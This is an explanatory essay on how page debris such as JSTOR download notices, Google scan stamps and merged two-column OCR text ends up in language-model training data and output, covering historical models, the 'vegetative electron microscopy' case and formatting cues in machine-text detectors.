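Near-matching text is common in training data generally. Shilov and colleagues sampled passages that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in The Pile and found that almost 30 percent had at least one other version with no more than four of 100 tokens changed. Ntumba reports that passages with 1,000 exact copies had over 20,000 near-duplicates in real training data.

Some developers change the training itself. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, describes Goldfish Loss, which leaves certain tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a complete passage. It chooses each one by a calculation on the preceding 50 tokens, so it omits the same tokens from exact copies of a passage, but a small change in those 50 tokens changes which ones it omits. The JSTOR notice is shorter than 50 tokens, so the calculation always includes some of the text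 above it, which is different on every page. A word left out of the loss on page 212 would probably be included on page 213, and the model would soon have trained on the whole notice.

### Traces in older corpora

Few people have looked for these notices in training text. The most useful figures come from Elazar and colleagues' audit of ten corpora, which include S2ORC and peS2o. S2ORC is a collection of academic papers from which Lo and colleagues removed headers and footers, and peS2o is a version of S2ORC filtered further for training language models.

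The researchers treated IP addresses as personal information and searched for them as four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. They took 100,000 documents from each corpus, inspected up to 100 matches, and multiplied the total number of matches by the share that were real addresses.

| Corpus | Matches | Inspected | Real addresses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 8,497,489 | 100 | 48% | 4.1 million |
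| peS2o | 239,912 | 12 | 0% | 0 |
| S2ORC | 373,095 | 0 | unknown | 0 |

Neither zero is strong evidence that the dataset contains no real addresses. The S2ORC sample contained no matches, so nobody checked any of that dataset's 373,095 matches. All twelve matches in the peS2o sample were false, but even if 22 percent of peS2o matches were real, a sample of twelve would include no real ones about one time in twenty. That rate would mean about 53,000 real addresses, enough for some 2,600 stamped articles of twenty pages each.

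The samples are also strangely small. If the matches in S2ORC were spread evenly over its 11.2 million documents, 100,000 documents would contain about 3,300 of them. The matches may be concentrated in a few documents. The rules that discard likely errors, such as numbers close to "ISBN" or "DOI", may also have removed most of them before inspection.

Notices with addresses were probably rare in both academic corpora, but their rarity does not show that the cleaning worked. S2ORC's full text comes only from open-access papers, and much of JSTOR's archive is behind a paywall. Lo and colleagues also took the text of 1.5 million papers from LaTeX source files, which are written before any download notice is added.

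The four million IP addresses in The Pile do not show that it contained many notices, because addresses also occur in server logs, software manuals and discussions among programmers. Searching for "This content downloaded from" would test this much more directly, and Elazar and colleagues' software can search a corpus for phrases.

The audit also listed the most common ten-token strings in each corpus. In S2ORC and peS2o, one of these was a row of reference numbers in square brackets, counting up from 1. These are citations from the papers themselves, not page debris. The list doesn't establish that download notices were rarer than these citations. The second line of the 2014 notice has only eight words, so every ten-token string that contains it also includes part of the time before it or the text after it. This would split the count among dozens of different strings.

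One publisher's notice did get through into S2ORC. Among the corpus's most duplicated documents are 26 copies of a text that begins "Abstract withdrawn" and continues with a publisher's list of reasons to submit a paper, such as "Convenient online submission" and "Thorough peer review". Another 35 copies begin by saying that the authors did not submit the abstract for online publication, then give another item from what appears to be the same list. A tool that removes headers and footers can easily miss an advertisement in the body of the page. These numbers are small for a corpus of 11 million documents, but they include only documents that match in full, so they exclude any ordinary article that ends with the same advertisement.

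### Looking for notices in output

No published study appears to have counted notices from JSTOR, preprint servers or publishers in language model output. Historical language models have produced "Digitized by Google", a simpler stamp with no details to fill in.

The closest observation for a general model comes from *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model. The report describes a test that gave the model the beginnings of documents from the last part of its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. Most bore little resemblance to them. For some English and French web pages, however, the model reproduced boilerplate such as page headers word for word and then wrote about a different topic. The report attributes this to incomplete deduplication of that source. The result shows that a model can remember the standard text around a document without remembering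 the document, as one would expect with a download notice.

Studies of memorization can miss notices by design. *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition* (Su, Vellore and colleagues, 2024) excluded publishers' boilerplate from its counts of reproduced news text. This was reasonable, because reproducing a standard sentence is weak evidence that a model has memorized a particular article. However, a low count in such a study is not evidence that models rarely print notices.

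Researchers could do a proper count with open models whose training text is also public. They would first search the corpus for the notice's fixed words and record every address. Then they would have the base model continue many passages of scholarly prose that contain no notice, and search its output for the same words. An address that occurs in the corpus points to memorization, and any other address is probably invented. Chance matches would be rare. If the corpus contained 100,000 different addresses, a random one would match about once in 43,000 tries.

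If one continuation in 10,000 contained a notice, researchers would need about 30,000 continuations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If they saw none, they could say only that the rate was probably below one in 10,000.

It would be cheaper to measure probabilities directly. Researchers could give the model a page that ends with a running foot and read off the probability of "This content downloaded from". They could then add a notice with an address that is not in the corpus, continue to the foot of the next page, and check how strongly the model expects the same address again. A control text with an unfamiliar sentence in place of the notice would show how much of this is ordinary copying. (Whether a line that names JSTOR also changes the model's predictions about the prose after it is a separate question.)

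Comparing the model with a second one would help show what training on the notices adds. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for computer programs, counting a function as memorized only if the model under study reproduces it closely and a reference model does not. Only 0.5 percent of functions met this test. The reference model also reproduced many functions, perhaps because it had trained on similar code or because the code was standard enough to predict from context.

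The ideal comparison would be a model trained on the same corpus without the download notices. An existing model would not work, because almost any large model was trained on some JSTOR notices. *Hubble* provides a precedent, with pairs of models whose training differed only in the planted passages. Researchers could plant notices in the same way, varying the number of stamped files and the number of pages in each. This would show how many notices it takes before a model prints one unprompted, and whether twenty copies in one article have the same effect as one copy in each of twenty articles.

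## Historical language models that print scanning marks

Some researchers and hobbyists train language models only on text from before a chosen year, so that the models contain no information about later events. Nearly all of this text comes from old print that was scanned and converted with OCR software, so scan stamps, running heads and page numbers are much more common in it than in the web pages most models learn from. One such model printed "Digitized by Google", the words Google adds at the foot of pages in its scanned books, according to its developer. This is the clearest known case of a scanning mark in generated prose.

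### Which model printed the stamp

TimeCapsuleLLM is a hobby project by Hayk Grigorian, a college student in Pennsylvania, who trains language models only on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. The project's page, *TimeCapsule LLM*, lists a scan stamp in the output among the faults of version 0.5, which otherwise wrote mostly grammatical Victorian prose.

| Version | Parameters | Training text |
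|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 million | 187 MB |
| 0.5 | 123 million | 435 MB |
| 1 | 700 million | 6.25 GB |
| 2 | 1.2 billion | 90 GB |

The size of the latest training set comes from Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) attributes the phrase to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the TimeCapsuleLLM project does not seem to have released a model of that size. *TimeCapsuleLLM 1800-1875 London* (Grigorian) lists models with 1.2 billion, 700 million, 300 million and 200 million parameters. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) also gives 1.2 billion for the largest, and the tables in *A Language Model from 1913* give 1.22 billion.

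Their sentence closely follows the project page, including the word "still", so they probably took the observation from there and applied it to the newest model. They tested the 1.2-billion-parameter model themselves and may have seen the stamp, but they give no example. The only first-hand report therefore concerns version 0.5, a model about a tenth of that size. It includes neither the surrounding text nor a count, so it doesn't show whether the stamp interrupted sentences or how often it appeared.

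It is not surprising that such a small model learned the phrase. At the Harvard collection's average of 2,100 characters per page, 435 MB is about 207,000 pages. If only one page in ten carried the stamp, the model would have trained on about 20,000 copies of the same three words.

The project page doesn't mention scanning marks in the output of version 1, but the training text contained them. The online preview of Grigorian's *TimeCapsuleLLM-v1-dataset* shows the openings of ten documents, and three begin with a notice that Google places at the front of its scans: "This is a digital copy of a book that was preserved for generations". One of the three copies reads "lhal w;ls preserved for general ions", so a search for the full sentence would miss it. OCR software must have read that notice from an image, whereas JSTOR's notice in Pace's article was extracted without errors. Library stamps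 were garbled more badly, as in "LI E) R.AR.Y" and "TOE GETTY CENITEF^", which was presumably "The Getty Center". If the ten documents were a random sample of the 6,940 in the dataset, anywhere from 7 to 65 percent of the 6,940 could open with Google's notice.

Version 1's output may also contain subtler traces of scanning. The project page prints the model's passage about 1834 as evidence that it had connected a date with a real event and with Lord Palmerston. The passage includes "as many re counted" and "will be'known". The first error could come from a word that was split at the end of a line and lost its hyphen. In the second, an apostrophe replaces a space, as if OCR had misread a speck of dirt. Both examples are weaker evidence than the stamp, because a weak model can also misplace a space without having seen the error in training.

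### Models with cleaner training text

Luo and colleagues cleaned their corpus much more thoroughly. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 percent of the text comes from the first release of Harvard's scanned books. That release predates the cleaning rules in *Institutional Books*, so the team wrote its own.

One set of rules removes marks that libraries added: ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", mottoes, catalogue identifiers and notes about donors. The main purpose was to keep out modern knowledge. A stamp from 1950 in a book from 1850 is text from after the cutoff, even if it reveals little about 1950. For the same reason, the team removed web addresses and codes left over from web pages.

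Other rules were designed to remove poor OCR but should also remove many stamps, running heads and page numbers. The team discarded fragments with a high share of capitals or symbols and, in the Harvard books, any paragraph shorter than 100 characters. The invented running head "THE HARBOUR COURT 213" fails both tests if it stands alone, because it has only 21 characters and its letters are all capitals. If the OCR has joined it to the paragraph below, it stays in the text. Harvard's notice about library fines was ordinary prose and probably long enough to pass the length test, so only the rules for library marks could have removed it.

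The team also rejoined words that a line or column break had split, such as "im-possible". They call this step conservative, presumably because it leaves doubtful cases alone. A missed repair leaves a visible break, but a wrong one can create a word that was not in the original text.

The check on TypewriterLM's instruction data, the example answers for its post-training, includes a separate repair for words that break across pages. A modern model writing these answers freely would introduce modern language, so Luo and colleagues accept an answer only if every word in it occurs in a particular old source passage or on a short list of function words like "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also occur in the passage.

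An exact comparison with the source would reject some good answers. For example, an answer might contain "unimportant" when the source, the invented article on the harbour court, has only "unim-" and "portant" with a running head between them. The checking program can rejoin words split across line or page breaks and separate words that OCR has run together, so it can accept "unimportant". It uses these repairs to decide which answers to keep and does not change the pretraining text.

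The check does not keep debris out of the answers. An answer that includes the page number "213" from its source passage would pass, as would one that includes "Digitized" if the stamp had survived in the passage. A language model that judges the answers' quality has to remove these, as do human reviewers for the smaller set of 1,000 examples. The larger set has 287,860 examples, and every answer in it is built from historical text. If debris gets through, TypewriterLM learns it as part of a good answer, which is unlikely to happen with an assistant trained on newly written answers.

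The published examples of TypewriterLM's output contain no obvious stamps, running heads or page numbers. They include nine definitions of words, such as "railway" and "coach", and three answers about events after 1913. But these are short replies to direct questions, some of them cut, and a long continuation of a book page would be a better test. The three answers show that some modern knowledge got into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of them to whole volumes that were too recent but passed the date filter because the catalogue gave the year their series began.

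*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) comes closest to counting these marks. Kocur trained three small models on 6.7 billion tokens of Polish print from 1800 to 1918, mostly newspapers and magazines. He removed lines with watermarks, web addresses or page numbers, which made up 0.3 percent of the text, and later excluded the 38 documents that still contained "digitized by". About 1 percent of the final documents include "http", so library web addresses remained in many of them.

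Kocur then had two of the models continue neutral prompts and searched the output for signs of later text, including "digitized by", web addresses, copyright notices and modern words such as "internet".

| Text searched | Passages with a modern marker |
|---|---|
| Model with 349 million parameters | 0 of 64 |
| Model with 107 million parameters | 1 of 64 |
| Real text kept out of training | 1 of 64 |

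The models produced these markers about as rarely as the real text did. The sample is small, though, and a model that printed a marker in 4.6 percent of passages would still have a one in twenty chance of scoring 0 of 64. The list also mixes scanning marks with ordinary modern words, and the count doesn't show which kind the single hit was. Comparing this result with TimeCapsuleLLM's suggests that a stamp mostly disappears from the output once it is rare in the training text. To confirm this, someone would have to train the same model on the uncleaned text as well.

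### How much conventional OCR slows learning

Debris and OCR errors can also make a model learn less from the same books. The best-known measurement of this effect is in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English. In a side experiment, the team trained models on different transcriptions of the same texts and averaged their results over 63 evaluations.

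| Transcription | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Conventional OCR | 30% |
| Conventional OCR, cleaned with regexes | 68% |
| Human transcription | 100% |

Regexes (regular expressions) are patterns that software uses to find and replace text of a certain form. The report's text rounds the middle figure to 70 percent. Based on the chart's figures, cleaning closed 54 percent of the gap between raw OCR and human transcription.

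Levine and colleagues describe the measure in two ways that are not equivalent. They call it learning efficiency, which would ordinarily mean that a model trained on raw OCR needs about 3.3 times as much computing to reach the same level of performance. They also describe it as the share of performance achieved with the same amount of computing. Their report does not define the measure further.

The published account does not separate page debris from misread letters. A human transcriber usually leaves out running heads and page numbers, rejoins split words, reads columns in the right order and spells the words correctly, so the 70-point gap could come from any combination of these. Regexes are good at removing debris because a line that contains only digits or Google's stamp has an obvious pattern. But they can also delete stray symbols and correct common misreadings, and the published account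 doesn't list the regexes the team used.

The report's example of bad OCR, a passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, mainly shows misread characters, such as "^he people" and "Emerald Cit4". The ends of some lines are also missing, but the passage contains no running head or page number.

Text in the wrong order may be a further cause. Kocur took 20 passages of about 400 characters each from his corpus and tried to correct them by hand. In the 11 he could correct, only 0.68 percent of the characters were wrong. He could not repair the other nine because lines from two columns alternated, a piece of another article had intruded, or a clause broke off in the middle of a word. With only 20 passages, the true share beyond repair could be anywhere from 23 to 68 percent. Newspapers also have more columns than books, so the problem may be smaller in talkie's mixture of sources. Still, a model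 can probably learn to ignore an occasional wrong letter more easily than it can learn from two articles mixed together.

A fairly simple experiment could isolate the effect of page debris. Researchers would add the running heads, page numbers and stamps back into the human transcriptions at the page breaks, then train another model on the result. Any drop below 100 percent would be due to debris alone. When talkie launched, outsiders could not do this with its corpus because the team had not released it. Simon Willison's blog post *Introducing talkie* quotes Levine as promising to publish more about the corpus and to try to share either the data or scripts to reproduce it.

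#### When better OCR adds modern facts

Newer OCR systems make fewer errors, but talkie's developers found that these systems inserted modern facts into old texts. They are vision-language models, which generate a page's text from an image, one token at a time. Where the print is unclear, they can fill the gap with whatever their training makes likely, and most of their training text is modern.

Other projects have had similar trouble. *Reading the unreadable* (2025) reports that a general image-to-text model far outperformed four purpose-built OCR engines on historical documents. Its most serious problem was hallucination, especially when the model got stuck repeating a phrase. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives whose developers decided to keep old and often faulty transcripts because they would rather lose information than add false information generated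 by software.

A conventional OCR error such as "Cit4" is plainly not what the author wrote, and a regex can find it. An invented fact in clean prose has no pattern to search for, and a model trained on it would learn it like any other fact. Talkie's developers are therefore building their own OCR system for old print.

### References to pages that do not exist

GPT-1914, a base model with 774 million parameters, shows a different effect of learning from printed books. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained it on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. They gave it a passage on film projection that ends by promising a word about "the application of cold light to instantaneous photography". The model's continuation begins:

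> The principle of its action has been already explained (p. 4).

There is no page 4 in the prompt or the continuation, and the prompt doesn't explain how cold light works. The model had learned that technical books refer back to earlier pages, and it produced such a reference in a suitable place.

Authors write cross-references as part of their argument, so they are not page debris, and a perfect human transcription would keep them. Only the number in a cross-reference depends on the page layout, and it stops being useful once the text no longer has pages. The sample is therefore poor evidence of OCR noise, though the odd spacing in "20 ° C." a few lines later might be a trace of it.

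The way such models train explains why the page numbers in their references don't correspond to anything. GPT-1914 uses the design of GPT-2, which normally processes 1,024 tokens at a time, or about two pages of a book. When page 90 of a training text referred to page 4, page 4 was outside the model's input, so the model had almost no opportunity to learn that the number has to match anything. At best, it could learn which numbers commonly follow "p."

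Note numbers should be easier to learn. The note is normally at the foot of the same page, so a model that processes two pages at a time will often have both the raised "3" after "merchants" and the note that begins with "3" in its input. It can learn to match them, provided that cleaning has not deleted the number in front of the note. Even a model that has learned this perfectly can seem to fail in a short sample, because the sample can end before the foot of the page. Researchers would need to generate two or three pages of text to check whether the matching notes appear.

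The published samples from the other models do not settle the question. Those in the reports on TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM and talkie contain no page references or note numbers. The excerpts from Kocur's models imitate a newspaper page. Given a prompt for news from Warsaw, the 107-million-parameter model abandons a story about an arrest after one line, prints the heading for a list of donations, and then opens a humour column with a parenthesis that never closes. The model's limited ability must be at least part of the reason, because the 349-million-parameter model learned from the same text and wrote three complete news items in a row. Training on scrambled columns could also have contributed.

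Traces of print may also make a model's prose look more authentic. Underwood and colleagues used a classifier to estimate when passages were written, then compared the estimated dates for real and generated text. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of dates, which is zero when distributions are identical, was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.310 for GPT-4o, a modern model given one period passage to imitate. The researchers think the classifier probably relied on coarse features of style. Page references and odd spacing could be among those features, in which case GPT-1914 scored well partly because it imitates the printed page. The researchers did not test this.

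### What this implies for large assistants

TimeCapsuleLLM shows that a model with very little capacity can learn a scanning mark and print it without being asked. When Luo and colleagues asked the project's 1.2-billion-parameter version about 394 events from before its cutoff, it never gave both the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. Yet a model a tenth of that size had already learned Google's stamp. Large models can learn such marks too, so whether they print them depends on how common the marks are in the training data, what the prompt looks like and what post-training changes.

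Suppose that one page in ten in a collection of scans carries the stamp. A base model trained only on that collection should print the stamp about once in every ten pages it writes. If the same scans make up 1 percent of a mixed corpus, the average over all kinds of text falls to one page in a thousand. But large models are good at identifying the kind of document they are continuing, so a large model trained on the mixed corpus should print the stamp nearly as often as the specialized model when given a page of Victorian prose with typical OCR errors, and almost never when given a modern English question about Lord Palmerston. This follows from the training objective, but nobody seems to have measured it.

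Post-training further weakens the comparison. Talkie's developers used a modern model to judge its answers during this stage. After post-training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in lists like a present-day chatbot, although its pretraining text was all supposed to predate 1931. If post-training can change the form of a model's answers that much, it can easily suppress a stamp.

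## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a term made from two merged columns

Some debris is harder to spot than a download notice because it looks like something the author wrote. About two dozen scientific papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique but doesn't exist. The real technique is *scanning* electron microscopy, which moves a beam of electrons across a specimen to form an image of its surface. In bacteriology, "vegetative" describes a growing cell, as opposed to a dormant spore.

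Several language models have completed passages from old bacteriology texts with the false term, making it the best-known case of a model learning an artifact of scanned pages as content. The scanning error probably explains fewer of the published uses than most news reports suggest.

### Two columns read as one

The likeliest source is a seven-page article on bacterial cell walls, *Cell wall lysis and the release of peptides in Bacillus species* (Strange, 1959), which the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed in two columns. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, proposed it as the source, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, from February 2025. At one point "vegetative" stands in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. The other line breaks in this diagram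 are approximate:

```
LEFT COLUMN                       RIGHT COLUMN

It is by no means certain         ... examined the effect by means of
what happens to the vegetative    electron microscopy ...
cell wall ...
```

A person reads down the left column and learns about the vegetative cell wall. Software that gets the reading order wrong and continues across the gap produces this:

> It is by no means certain ... examined the effect by means of what happens to the vegetative electron microscopy ... cell wall

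If software reads a page of 50 rows straight across both columns, it makes 50 false joins across the gap and 49 more between the end of each right-hand line and the start of the next left-hand line. Most are obviously broken, like "certain ... examined". But occasionally a left-hand line ends with an adjective and the line opposite begins with a noun, and the result looks like a term.

The 1959 article comes up in a Google search for the phrase, which supports Magazinov's theory if the search was for the exact phrase. An ordinary search would show only that the article contains all three words. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the error to two papers from the 1950s in the same journal.

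### Discovery and the publishers' responses

In November 2022 a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. He commented on the paper under a pseudonym on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and told Magazinov, who found more examples through Google Scholar. Most of the papers had authors from Iran. Retraction Watch counted nearly two dozen papers in February 2025, and Snoswell and colleagues reported 22 that April. In 2026 the business magazine Inc. Russia still wrote "at least 22", apparently repeating the earlier count. A new search would be harder to interpret because it would also find papers that discuss the error.

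The phrase is now one of the warning signs that the Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool, checks for in 130 million articles every week. The tool has flagged 78 papers in the journal that published the ibuprofen study. That figure must cover all the tool's warning signs, since a Google Scholar search found far fewer papers with this phrase in all journals combined.

Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024 for reasons that included compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases", so the term was at most one of the reasons. Another publisher, MDPI, kept a different paper and changed the term in it to "scanning electron microscopy".

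Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which had appeared in a paper in its journal *Industrial Crops and Products* in February 2024. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted it as a short way of writing "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper's senior author was an editor at the journal.

The explanation doesn't fit the paper. The sentence is about cellulose that bacteria made from date syrup, and Magazinov pointed out that bacterial cellulose is hardly a vegetative structure. A reader commenting on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Language Hat, added that the paper is a literature review. The sentence summarizes a 2011 study that used scanning electron microscopy. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier later issued a correction.

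### A second origin in Persian

The phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. In Persian (also called Farsi), the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" are nearly identical:

| Persian | Meaning | Third letter |
|---|---|---|
| روبشی | scanning | one dot below |
| رویشی | vegetative | two dots below |

In Farsi, one extra dot changes the word for "scanning" to the word for "vegetative", so a typing or reading mistake could produce the phrase in an otherwise correct translation. Readers suggested this after the first article, and later that month Retraction Watch published a follow-up on whether the phrase was a Farsi typo.

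This explains the early papers better than the merged columns do. It accounts for the Iranian authors, and for why many of the papers, as a Language Hat reader found, keep the abbreviation for scanning electron microscopy, as in "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". One paper follows that phrase with the model number of a Philips instrument. The authors evidently meant an ordinary scanning microscope.

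The abbreviation alone wouldn't prove a mistranslation, because people who disguise plagiarism by swapping in synonyms also leave abbreviations unchanged. Language Log's *Tortured phrases* quotes a paper that calls the peak signal-to-noise ratio the "pinnacle flag to clamor proportion (PSNR)". Each replacement in that phrase is a rough synonym of the original word, whereas "vegetative" and "scanning" are not synonyms in English and are easy to confuse only in Persian.

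Magazinov had suggested that a language model picked up the phrase from the 1959 article and put it into machine-written text, which other papers then plagiarized. This is unlikely for the first two papers, which appeared before OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), the earliest model known to complete text with the phrase. Later papers could have taken it from a model, but their authors could also have copied it from the earlier papers or made the same mistake in Persian. It isn't clear from the published evidence which of these happened.

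The two origins, which Snoswell and colleagues call a remarkable coincidence, may be less remarkable than they seem. If one word in 300 in articles on bacterial spores is "vegetative", one in 1,000 is "electron", and each page has 50 rows, the two words should meet across the column gap about once in 6,000 pages. Libraries have scanned a great many pages of bacteriology, and people looked for this particular join only after the phrase had appeared in modern papers.

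The two errors could also have reinforced each other. One Language Hat reader imagined a translator who doubted the phrase, searched for it, found the badly scanned article and took it as confirmation. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### Testing language models for the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. The printed page gives the correct continuation, such as "vegetative cell wall" after "what happens to the". A model that strongly prefers "vegetative electron microscopy" has probably trained on text that contained the error.

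| Model | Released | Completed the text with the false term |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | no |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | no |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | yes, consistently |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 (version tested) | yes, as the likeliest completion |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | yes |

The account includes figures only for GPT-3.5. The model's 17 most likely completions of one passage all contained the term, and the researchers reported that these were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. If only two continuations were possible, that ratio would give the false term a probability of 69 percent. The account doesn't include the number of passages the researchers tried or how often each model failed.

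They then compared what is known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could do this because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl among GPT-3's sources. Many developers use it, which could explain why Claude 3.5, from a different company, gave the same completion.

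The false term has been observed in model output, but how it got into the models is inferred. Snoswell and colleagues do not report finding the merged line in Common Crawl, which contains millions of gigabytes of data. They point out that few researchers outside large technology companies can work at that scale.

The older models are a weak comparison. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so neither training set is likely to include many articles from *Bacteriological Reviews*. GPT-3 also had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and larger models memorize far more passages that occur only a few times. The difference could therefore come from model size as well as data. Even if it comes entirely from the data, it shows when OpenAI first trained on the error, which could already have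 been online for years.

GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from Common Crawl, but also from two collections of books whose contents OpenAI has not described in detail. Even if the source was Common Crawl, the phrase need not have come from a scan, because the collection consists mainly of web pages and journals usually put abstracts on web pages. The two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, were early enough to be in GPT-3's training data.

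The choice of prompts does support the scan as the source of the phrase. A model trained on the phrase only in Iranian abstracts should produce it in descriptions of microscopes, but in a passage about bacterial spores it should still produce "vegetative cell", which is far more common. This argument depends on the exact prompt, though. If the snippet already contained words from both columns, such as "by means of", a model could plausibly continue with "electron microscopy" even if it had never trained on the merged line.

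Researchers could settle much of this without searching all of Common Crawl. It has an index of web addresses, so they could look up the copies of the 1950s articles and the Iranian abstracts and see which contained the phrase before 2020. That would not prove that OpenAI's filters kept those pages.

Researchers could also check what the models write after the false term. A model that has memorized the merged page should continue with the next words of the right column and then jump back to "cell wall", while one that has only learned the phrase as a technical term should continue with a normal sentence about microscopy.

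#### How permanent a "digital fossil" is

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove. They suggest it may now be permanently embedded, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

The error's presence in two later models is weak evidence that it is permanent. Developers can pretrain a new model from scratch on different text, and the error persists only if that text contains it too. Accounts of the case name no model newer than these two, which were several generations old by late 2026. A retest would now be harder to interpret, since recent models have probably been trained on news stories about the phrase, which could lead a model either to complete the passage with the false term or to avoid it.

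The fossil comparison fits the text outside the models better than the models themselves. The phrase now appears in published papers, their corrections and articles explaining the mistake, and correcting the original scan would not remove it from any of them. Some developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that this would make such problems more common.

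### Why filters and readers miss it

The merged phrase occurs only once, in the middle of the text, so a filter that removes repeated lines, like the one used on Harvard's books, would miss it.

A spelling check wouldn't find the term either, since all three words are real. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on a large open training collection, describes a more precise tool, a 400-million-parameter model that labels individual tokens as likely OCR errors. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 documents in which people had marked the errors. To catch "vegetative electron microscopy", the model would have to flag a correctly spelled word because of the word next to it.

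Filters that measure how predictable a text is have a different problem, because one odd phrase barely changes the average for a page. If a model assigns "electron" a probability of one in 10,000 after "vegetative", that token has a surprisal of about 13 bits, which adds only 0.02 bits per token when averaged over a page of 650 tokens. A genuine but rare technical term would add about as much.

Such a filter should do much better when software has merged the columns across a whole page, because the text then breaks at every row. A false term is therefore most likely to survive when the software merged only a line or two and left the rest of the page readable. Checking whole pages for scrambled text would remove many unnoticed false terms but miss those in isolated lines.

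Filtering out the phrase is easy now that people know about it, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove legitimate references, including their own article. Extracting the text of the old pages again with the columns in the right order would be a better repair because it would correct every false join on them.

As a Language Hat reader observed, someone who knows about electron microscopes can easily skim "vegetative electron microscopy (SEM)" and read the first word as "scanning". Reviewers and editors at several journals let the phrase through. The people who rate a model's answers during post-training would probably miss it too, especially if they weren't biologists.

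### Other merged columns

Column merging is common, and newer software can do it too. *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) describes an attempt to digitize a 129-page Estonian-German word list from 1732 with a language model that reads images. The model handled the two columns perfectly in its chat application. Through its programming interface, the same model often read entries straight across the page and left out large parts of the text, including the entire right column. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separated the columns correctly.

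Reading across a dictionary's columns can attach a headword to the wrong definition, and the result may look like a valid entry. The researchers caught the problem while making the digital edition, and there is no sign that a model later learned any of the false entries.

No other term made from merged columns seems to be as well documented, with a likely source page, published uses and tests of several models. That may be because people find these terms by accident. The method Snoswell and colleagues used only works on a phrase that someone already suspects.

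Researchers could also start from the scanned pages and search for other merged terms. For every two-column page in a public archive, software could list the word pairs that sit side by side across the gap between columns, keep those that look like technical terms, and discard any that already occur in correctly extracted text. Researchers could then test whether models treat the remaining pairs as real terms. Such a list would have included "vegetative electron" before anyone published it.

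## Line breaks as the difference between human and generated abstracts

Assistants seem to write academic prose without the layout traces that stored copies of human articles often contain. The best evidence comes from research on detectors, programs that judge whether a person or a model wrote a text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of human and machine-written scientific texts that researchers use to test detectors. In the three sets made up of arXiv abstracts, the human abstracts typically have a line break about every 76 characters, while the generated ones have long unbroken lines.

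### A classifier that never sees a word

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a simple logistic regression classifier on 27 measurements of each text. These include the length of the text and its words, how often words repeat, and the rates of digits, capitals and punctuation marks. The measurements don't include which words the text contains. Four describe formatting: the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

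The study uses two scores. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of texts labelled "machine" that really are) with recall (the share of machine texts that get the label):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that labels every text human scores 0.667 for the human class and 0 for the machine class, so its macro-F1 is 0.333.

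| Set | Four formatting features (AUC) | All 27 features (macro-F1) | All 27 after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.729 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.746 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.752 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.547 | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| CHEAT | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.831 |

Normalizing replaces every line break and run of spaces with a single space, and converts quotation marks and dashes to plain ones. It greatly reduces the classifier's performance on the arXiv sets but barely affects it on the other seven. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, formatting hardly differs between human and machine texts, and the classifier relies mainly on average word length. CHEAT's human abstracts, which come from IEEE's online library, show that human abstracts do not always contain line breaks.

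The counts for the arXiv sets show how crude the cue is:

| Set | Double space, human | Double space, machine | Line break, human | Line break, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 53.1% |
| SemEval 2024 | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 66.3% |
| COLING 2025 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 90.6% | 26.3% |
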